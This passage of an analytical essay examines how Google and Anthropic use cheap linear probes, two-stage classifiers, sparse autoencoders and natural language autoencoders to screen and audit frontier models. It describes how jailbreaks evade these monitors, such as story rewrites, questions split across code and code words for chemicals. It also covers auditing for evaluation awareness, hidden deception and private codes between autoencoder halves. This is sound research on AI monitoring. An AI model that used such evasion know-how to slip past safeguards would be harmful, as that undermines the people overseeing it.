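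Kramár and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The probes read one layer of the model and check only prompts, so they cannot stop an answer that turns harmful halfway through. The main tests cover a single kind of misuse, and some of the test labels may be wrong. The probes' most serious weakness is against people who adapt their attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google still deployed probes, which suggests that it wanted a layer of defence that used little compute more than it wanted a complete one. The low operation count also leaves out labour. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for helping to add probes to production Gemini.

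### Anthropic's expensive classifiers and their replacement

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers worked as a safeguard but cost too much to run. They were separate language models that read prompts and responses and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were named after the written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content that guided their training. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

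In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues looked for detectors that needed less computation. They trained several on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The actual overheads depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models, so the team used illustrative figures, which put a probe at 0.1% of the main model's computation, the lowest of the methods they tested. Their best probes performed between separate classifiers with 2% and 9% overheads. Retraining only the model's last layer, with an overhead of about 4%, did better than any probe and slightly better than a separate classifier with a 25% overhead.

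It became more attractive as the first stage of a pair. The total cost of such a system is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. With a probe at 0.1%, a second stage as expensive as the main model, and 5% of prompts passed on (an invented share), the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1%. In the team's tests, pairs like this cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. Nobody had yet attacked the probes directly, however, and the researchers pointed out that an attacker who fools the cheap stage never faces the expensive one.

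Anthropic's next system at first needed even more compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, or tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that sees only the answer can't tell what the code words mean, so the team switched to one that reads each answer together with its prompt. This roughly halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but it used 50% more compute than the old system. A two-stage version made of ordinary language models reduced the compute needed, and a probe reduced it much further.

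This probe has a harder job than Google's, because it has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels apply to whole exchanges. If the probe learned from every token equally, it would become suspicious of any harmless opening that sometimes leads to a harmful answer. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position t in the training loss by

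wₜ ∝ exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A harmful exchange can begin with low scores at almost no penalty as long as the probe becomes confident later. In a harmless exchange, a confident alarm anywhere is heavily penalised.

The probe reads every layer but still needs little compute. The team estimates that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the language model also made different mistakes, so combining them caught attacks that either alone would have missed. The final system sends suspicious exchanges to the language model and bases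 its verdict on a weighted sum of both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model.

The team ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. If that generation added 23.7% to the model's computation, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The main gain was the reduction in computation, since the two-stage system without a probe refused less traffic, 0.036%, but used eight times as much computation. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked across all eight test questions.

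The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published strikingly similar designs in the same month. It overstates the case in calling the two efforts independent, because Google's researchers cite Anthropic's 2025 study and tested its moving-average probe. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence that cost pushes companies towards probes than two independent designs would be. Cost pressure also produces two-stage systems that may not involve interpretability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the first stage of OpenAI's system as a lightweight filter that identifies the topic of a conversation.

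### Screening Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general access, so the release relied on safeguards. The first stage of the cybersecurity safeguard is a probe that screens all traffic. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a trained language model, and the two together determine whether to block them. When they block a conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in most products.

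To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking, added versions disguised with the jailbreaks that worried it most, and continually included new attacks found by automated red-teamers. It favoured long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these would allow the most widespread abuse. On a benchmark in which the model must write working exploits for browser flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a fair amount of work before it was blocked.

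Testers found the system hard, but not impossible, to break. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards. About 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced two jailbreaks, each limited to one task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours and got through several steps of some longer tasks after about two more days. None of these tests measured the probe's contribution separately from the language model's. The bounty participants also attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, which Anthropic says are not an exact match because each model needs its own probe.

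For users, the main drawback of these safeguards was false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the week of the launch got an answer from a weaker model. The filter stopped blocking that question within about a day. Help Net Security reports that by November, Anthropic had recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. Once a probe has made screening take almost no compute, the remaining drawback is mostly the requests it wrongly blocks, and reducing compute further does not reduce their number.

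### Choosing where to spend

Anthropic also uses probes to decide where to apply methods that need more compute. Its SAE monitoring of Mythos Preview covered only a sample of transcripts. For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Claude sorted and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and an AI investigator examined the most concerning ones, mainly with an NLA. In one transcript, a probe for instruction violations flagged a search that the model abandoned after one step. The NLA text suggested that the model believed it was running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

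The saving from this selection is enormous. Full NLA coverage costs about 500 forward passes per token. If the probes picked out one transcript in 1,000 and the investigator applied the NLA to one token in 100 of those (both invented rates), the average cost would be

500 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.005

forward passes per token, or half a percent of the cost of running the model on the same transcripts. A method that is far too expensive to run on everything becomes affordable once a cheap one has chosen where to look. Full NLA coverage of live traffic remains out of the question, but Anthropic's audits show that occasional use is not.

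### Where the cost explanation fails

Cost is a poor explanation for when probes reached production. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper, and the probes have been cheap since then. A probe saves money only if a company would otherwise pay for something more expensive, and few companies had a reason to run a large classifier on every request until their models could give serious help with weapons or hacking. Probes also had to become reliable enough for production. The standard version was as cheap as the one Google selected, but it would have missed almost any attack inside a long prompt.

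Compute cost is an even weaker explanation for the limited use of interpretability in release decisions. A developer prepares a major release a few times a year and can spend weeks of computing on an audit without noticeably changing the cost of the model. If cost were the main obstacle, expensive interpretability methods should have influenced release decisions the most, yet no release is known to have depended on them.

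Compute also only partly explains the choice of methods for live safeguards. Running NLAs on every token would take too much of it, and the largest SAE dictionaries probably would too. But a million-feature encoder would add only about 8% in the invented model, well below the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers. Running it only on the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passed on would add less than half a percent, and a short list of chosen features would take no more compute than a set of probes. Both companies still used an ordinary language model that reads the text for the second stage. Compute can't explain that choice, so the case against SAEs as live detectors has to depend on how well their features work.

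## Reconstruction error and results against simpler methods

Two complaints about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could explain their absence from Google's and Anthropic's live safeguards. One is that an SAE loses part of every activation, and the lost part may contain the information a safeguard needs. The other is that simpler methods do the same job better. People often conflate the two, but they have different implications. If the lost information is the obstacle, we would expect companies to have also avoided natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which lose a great deal too.

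### What a reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually report the error through the fraction of variance explained (FVE). For an activation z, its reconstruction ẑ and the average activation μ,

FVE = 1 − E‖z − ẑ‖² / E‖z − μ‖²

where E is an average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and guessing the average activation every time gives 0.

FVE is easy to overrate because it compares squared lengths. At an FVE of 0.7, the residual z − ẑ has 30% of the squared length of the centred activation z − μ, so it is typically about 55% as long (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). At an FVE of 0.9, it is still about a third as long.

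An average over ordinary text is also a poor measure of how well an SAE captures rare events. Suppose a model represents an intention to sabotage its task on one token in 100,000, and this representation supplies 4% of the squared length of a typical centred activation when it occurs (both figures are invented). An SAE that misses it completely loses 0.04 × 0.00001, or 4 × 10⁻⁷, of the total variance. Its FVE drops from 0.7 to 0.6999996, so learning a feature for the signal would barely improve the training objective. A probe on the original activation could still detect the signal easily, because the signal's length is √0.04, or 20%, of the activation's length. An ordinary token would have a component of about 1% in that direction if the variation were even across 8,192 dimensions.

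A high FVE can also hide errors on common content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction has a share w₁ of the variance, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported error. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction had about 99.89% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, roughly 890 times the reported error.

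Qwen is an extreme case. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is only about 2.1 times the reported error, and scaling activations before training reduces the problem in several other released SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training their NLAs. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 may therefore preserve as much useful content as an SAE with a reported FVE of 0.99.

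### What the error does to the model's predictions

In another common test, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They measure this as the increase in cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Delisle and Tan call this increase the splice cost.

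Many papers convert this increase into a recovered fraction, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal cross-entropy, H* is its cross-entropy when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its cross-entropy when researchers set the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer severely damages the model's predictions, so H₀ is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In an invented example where the normal value is 2 and the zeroed value is 12, an SAE that recovered 98.2% of the difference would still raise the cross-entropy to 2.18.

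That increase is large for a language model, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) showed. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on the usual measure of recovery. But when the team inserted the SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI listed this among the method's limitations in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*.

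A safeguard can read the features while the model runs on its original activations, so a product would not need to run on the reconstructions. The performance lost when reconstructions replace the activations matters because it indicates how much the features miss.

Larger dictionaries help, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders. One part shrinks as the dictionary grows. The other depends only on k, the number of active features:

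floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 128 active features, an unlimited dictionary would still leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. This estimate extrapolates well beyond anything the team trained. They suggested that some of the unexplained variance could be unstructured noise, and losing that would not matter to anyone looking for concepts.

Work since then has reduced the error in several ways, mostly on much smaller models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single subject area explained about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope ones. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind fine-tuned selected SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, using the loss

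L = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the reconstruction shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The factor α puts the two on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the KL term. This loss is a sensible response to the complaint that SAE capacity goes to variance the model hardly uses, although it still averages over ordinary text.

Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs, with 64 active features per token, left between 12% and 33% of the content outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by 33.9% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

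Some newer SAEs score almost perfectly but use too many active features for anyone to read the full list for every token. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.5% of the cross-entropy after training on 5 million tokens and 99.7% after 500 million. They used about 1,700 to 1,900 active features per token to describe an activation of 2,304 numbers. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the width of the activation.

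The NLAs that Anthropic evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. An outside replication on a Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 0.70 with a fifth of the data Anthropic had used to reach 0.75. These results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4, but reconstruction errors were still large in 2026 whenever the description was short enough to read.

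### Detecting a concept that someone has already named

Whether the missing part matters depends on the task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, where labels make success easy to measure. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data was poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn a coincidental pattern than one that can use every number in the activation.

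The study, published at ICML in 2025, used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on a front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The researchers took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They then trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the original activations.

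A researcher who tries enough SAEs on enough tasks can always find one that beats the baselines by luck. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data and then uses it on unseen test data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this practitioner's results. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

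With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC would have fallen slightly. The team then made the conditions harder:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
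| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts altered on eight tasks, for instance by changing the language | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, essentially the linear probe described earlier.

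The failure under distribution shift is the most damaging, because a safeguard constantly receives prompts unlike its training examples. Some of the SAE probes had included irrelevant features. For example, the eight features chosen to detect the phrase "living room" included one for materials used in scientific experiments. After a language model ranked the features by relevance and the team dropped the lowest-ranked ones, results improved on two of the three tasks they examined. The team could make this repair because the features were readable, but the plain probe had not needed it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described these results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

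In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a test much closer to a production safeguard. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other sources and used two jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking only for the number of words in a dangerous request.

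Linear probes on the original activations were nearly perfect, even on the shifted set. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on data similar to its training set but distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

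One further experiment tested reconstruction error itself. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, so that a probe could use every number in ẑ and not just a few features. A linear probe's score splits into two parts,

w · z = w · ẑ + w · (z − ẑ)

and a probe on the reconstruction has access only to the first. These probes also did significantly worse than probes on the original activations when the prompts were unfamiliar. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, which is strong evidence for the complaint about error. It was not the whole problem, though, since the single-feature probe failed on the training data as well. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a real concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent, only a mixture that a probe can assemble from labels.

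SAEs did help the team in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences before the main comparison, which made it somewhat unfair to SAEs because the linear probes benefited from the cleaned data. The team thought they could probably have found the differences in other ways, and Kantamneni and colleagues had matched SAEs at finding dataset faults by using simpler tools.

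Smith and colleagues said their own results would not have been enough to make them change direction without other groups' negative results and the shortage of convincing wins anywhere. They deprioritised basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool, and still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. They also concluded that linear probes could provide monitoring with little compute, and Google later used such probes in Gemini.

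### Changing what a model does

Steering is a different test, because the feature has to change the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering and detection on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's features, which should have favoured the SAEs. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

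For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model judged how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, giving each a score of 0, 1 or 2. The final score is the harmonic mean

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever therefore scores nothing. The researchers chose the strength of the steering separately for each concept and method, using half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

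| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as a direction. It takes almost no computing, yet it beat the SAEs on both tasks. When the team used labelled examples to find the best SAE feature for detection, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the published labels were therefore poor guides to what the features detect. But 0.917 is barely better than the score from counting words, and anyone with labelled examples could train a probe instead.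 Choosing better features for detection did not improve steering.

The table is also evidence against the simple claim that companies adopt whatever wins a benchmark. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, and Google and Anthropic adopted them for detection. Prompting won at steering by a wide margin, but it can't replace other steering methods in every case. Auditors who want to reduce a model's evaluation awareness gain little by telling it that it isn't being tested, since the statement may itself suggest a test. Anthropic's auditors instead used vectors computed by subtracting activations, much like the difference-in-means baseline.

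Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, finding that SAEs can steer nearly as well as LoRA if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Many of the SAEs' poor scores on AxBench may therefore reflect bad labels rather than bad features. But LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison, and a supervised procedure gives up the main attraction of SAEs, that they need no labels.

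In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They used 90 SAEs, covering three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To score an SAE's interpretability, they had a language model describe each sampled feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate that feature. They scored steering with AxBench's method, then checked for every pair of SAEs whether the more interpretable one also steered better.

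The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54. It fell as more features became active and was slightly negative at 520, but there were only 15 SAEs at each level, so the negative value could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many interpretable features have little effect on the output. For example, a feature can respond reliably to texts about cake, yet adding it to an activation hardly changes what the model writes. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting the features with the largest changes improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among those features, interpretability no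 longer correlated with steering performance. The study, which appeared at ICLR 2026, undercuts the idea that making features more interpretable will by itself make them better for steering, though it does not show that interpretable features are useless. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of this account because they found that successful steering may not require very sparse features.

### Finding concepts that nobody named

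In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. In probing and steering, a person names the concept first. A reconstruction can't hold more information than the activation it came from, so SAEs start at a disadvantage when a probe can be trained directly on the activation. But someone has to choose a concept before training a probe, and Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to listing candidate concepts when nobody knows which ones matter.

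Their main example is a method for finding out why some news headlines get more clicks than others. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe those features. The descriptions become hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. In the published comparison, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and people rated its results as more helpful. SAEs have therefore beaten serious baselines, though on a social science task.

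Errors do less harm when an SAE is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector, where every miss is a product failure. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis, researchers can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so the test can still be sound even if the feature misses half of the relevant headlines.

Peng and colleagues (ICML 2026) acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. In production, whether they are more important depends on the decision. A live safeguard mostly acts on known concepts, because the company has to decide what to block before it can block it. Even when a jailbreak is new, the underlying request usually belongs to a category the company already blocks. For release decisions, companies also specify in advance which dangerous capabilities their thresholds cover.

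Discovery is more useful in training. The researchers who studied Claude's unexpected replies in Russian had no reason to build a probe for "the user is secretly a native Russian speaker" until that idea appeared in the NLA's output. Peng and colleagues cite a similar use of SAEs on human preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use to train chat models. The SAE features showed that people had favoured toxic answers in some of the data. A developer who learns this before training can remove those examples. The alignment part of a pre-deployment audit also needs discovery, since auditors are partly looking for behaviour nobody has thought to test.

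The division is less clear in practice. Anthropic used contrasting texts to pick some of the SAE features for monitoring Claude Mythos Preview. It could have trained probes on the same texts, and AxBench suggests that the probes would have been better detectors. Its use of features carried over from earlier investigations was closer to what Peng and colleagues recommend. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used probes for known concepts and an NLA for open-ended reading, which left little for an SAE to do. Cost may also have contributed to the change.

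### Error, or no advantage?

The use of NLAs counts heavily against reconstruction error as the main cause. At an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, their residuals are 45% to 63% as long as the centred activation. Anthropic's auditors still used NLAs on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and one NLA reading led them to the faulty training data.

Lower reconstruction error also did not always mean more useful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models. The one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions revealed information known to be in the activation. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Within each model, the descriptions did become more informative as the FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus NLA improved from 83% to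 86%. In some early experiments that skipped the initial training on summaries, the text degenerated into nonsense while the FVE rose, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

Reconstruction error still limits what companies can do with a method. An auditor who reads a surprising claim in an NLA description can look for independent evidence, as the team did when it searched the training data. A description that never mentions deception is much weaker evidence that deception is absent, because it could be in the part of the activation that the NLA failed to reconstruct. The same holds for an SAE in which no deception feature is active. Autoencoders are therefore better at providing leads than at ruling things out, and a safeguard has to rule out an attack on every prompt it lets through.

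Even an SAE with no reconstruction error would contain only the same information as the activation, which a linear probe already reads directly with almost no compute. The SAE could still outperform the probe if its features helped a classifier generalise from poor data, but Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage and didn't find it. Removing the error would fix one of the SAE's weaknesses as a detector without giving a company a clear reason to switch. The lack of an advantage over probes therefore explains the absence of SAEs from live safeguards better than reconstruction error does, and Smith and colleagues gave it as their reason for reducing their own work on SAEs.

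Baselines are harder to apply when the goal is discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five of their tests, so the tests don't show that an NLA is needed. The case for NLAs depends on their finding things the model represents but never writes down. The clearest comparison comes from an audit of a model with a planted objective, in which NLAs helped an investigating agent find the cause and SAEs did not reliably help. The researchers could score this comparison only because they had planted the objective themselves.

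## Missing ground truth

An auditor examining a real model has no planted objective to check the findings against. Nobody recorded which concepts the model learned in training, so the auditor can't look up whether a feature labelled "deception" represents deception. A company that can't tell whether an interpretation is correct has good reason not to act on it. If this is the obstacle, methods whose results people can check should have spread further into production decisions than other methods.

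Probes in live safeguards fit this prediction well. The experts who labelled prompts for Google's Gemini probes did not need to know anything about Gemini's activations, because they could tell whether a prompt asked for help with a cyberattack by reading it. The team could then use the labels to count misses and false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that learning from labels limits researchers to training on cases where they can somehow obtain the answer.

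A probe loses its advantage when the question is about the model itself. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from synthetic prompts, some of which announced a test while others described the same situation without calling it a test. The labels described the prompts correctly, but they couldn't show whether the model suspects a test in a conversation where nobody mentions one. Anthropic found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with readings from its natural language autoencoder (NLA), and it had no third source to show which of the two was wrong.

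### Why a plausible label is weak evidence

Researchers might label a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) "concealment" because the texts that activate it most all involve someone hiding something. The feature might respond to spy fiction, to words like "secretly", or to the model's own plan to hide something. The top texts are compatible with all three explanations, and an auditor cares mostly about the model's own plan.

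Random networks are a good test of how informative such labels are. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with random parameters has no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Yet *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the usual automatic scores were no different for the two kinds of network. This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different activations, which leaves regularities for an SAE to pick up. A good score is therefore evidence that a feature follows some pattern in text, but weak evidence that the model learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it.

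SAEs also differ from one training run to the next. Another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reports this result, which makes it harder to argue that a dictionary lists the model's own concepts. Two dictionaries may both be useful, but an auditor who finds no feature for sabotage can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or whether another run would have found it.

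NLA descriptions sound plausible partly because of how NLAs are trained. Anthropic first trained its NLAs on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases. The style of those summaries persisted through the rest of training, so a description would sound like a model's thoughts whether or not it was accurate.

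### False statements in natural language autoencoders

An NLA description usually mixes claims about the model with claims about the text the model was processing. The claims about the text can be checked, and they often fail. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) took descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and split them into single claims. They then used a language model to judge whether the source text supported each claim. They gave a second judge only the description and had it answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense.

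| Model the NLA reads | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Questions answered correctly from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

These rates overstate how often the NLA's descriptions are false, because "unsupported" covers anything the source neither states nor implies. A true remark about the model's plans could therefore count as an error. The models are also much smaller than Claude. Still, many of the errors are inventions. One source gave a musician's real name, but the description gave several other names that contradicted each other.

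Descriptions this unreliable can still be useful because their invented details tend to stay on topic. The Opus 4.6 NLA, given a text about Korean historical records, cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned, but it was a chronicle of the right dynasty. A reader who ignored the citation would still learn what the text was about.

More training doesn't remove the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

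Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for the cause in what the training rewards. Take a description z with reconstruction score r(z), change one claim c to a false alternative, and call the result z′. The description depends on that claim by

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

If Δr is near zero, training does not favor the true version. The test detected such dependence in only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA. That is a lower bound, and perhaps a loose one, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

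Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result with a different method, using an NLA's own reconstructor to compare descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above versions with one falsified claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The descriptions therefore identified the activation well, but the test did not reliably distinguish true claims about it from nearly true ones.

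Worse, the two halves of an NLA could develop a private code, in which a false phrase reliably carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. This happened in all five standard training runs on Dingeto's toy model, where the researcher knew every fact in advance. It doesn't seem to have happened in the large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French with little loss of FVE, and Denamganaï also found that rewording did little harm, so the false statements there probably don't carry much hidden information.

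To decide which of these statements to discount, the auditors check factual claims against the transcript and favour themes and claims that recur. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more often true. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets also separates true claims from false ones on average, but the measure is too noisy to settle any single case. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the company tries to corroborate a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it.

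Researchers derived these rules from claims about the text, which an auditor can check anyway, but nobody knows how well the rules carry over to claims about the model's beliefs. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring readings come from the same verbalizer and overlapping context, so a systematic mistake would be repeated too.

Training for accuracy has the same limit. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that rewarding true claims during a brief final stage of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. One changed from a Korean-language event at a university to an "academic event" that was "likely" at a university. The judge that scored the claims neither rewarded nor penalized those about the model's inner state,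 because it had nothing to check them against. The method therefore most directly improves claims about the text, which auditors needed the least help with.

### What happens when researchers change the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. Good reconstruction doesn't establish faithfulness. Changing the state and observing the output comes closer. In an early success, Anthropic researchers turned up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge.

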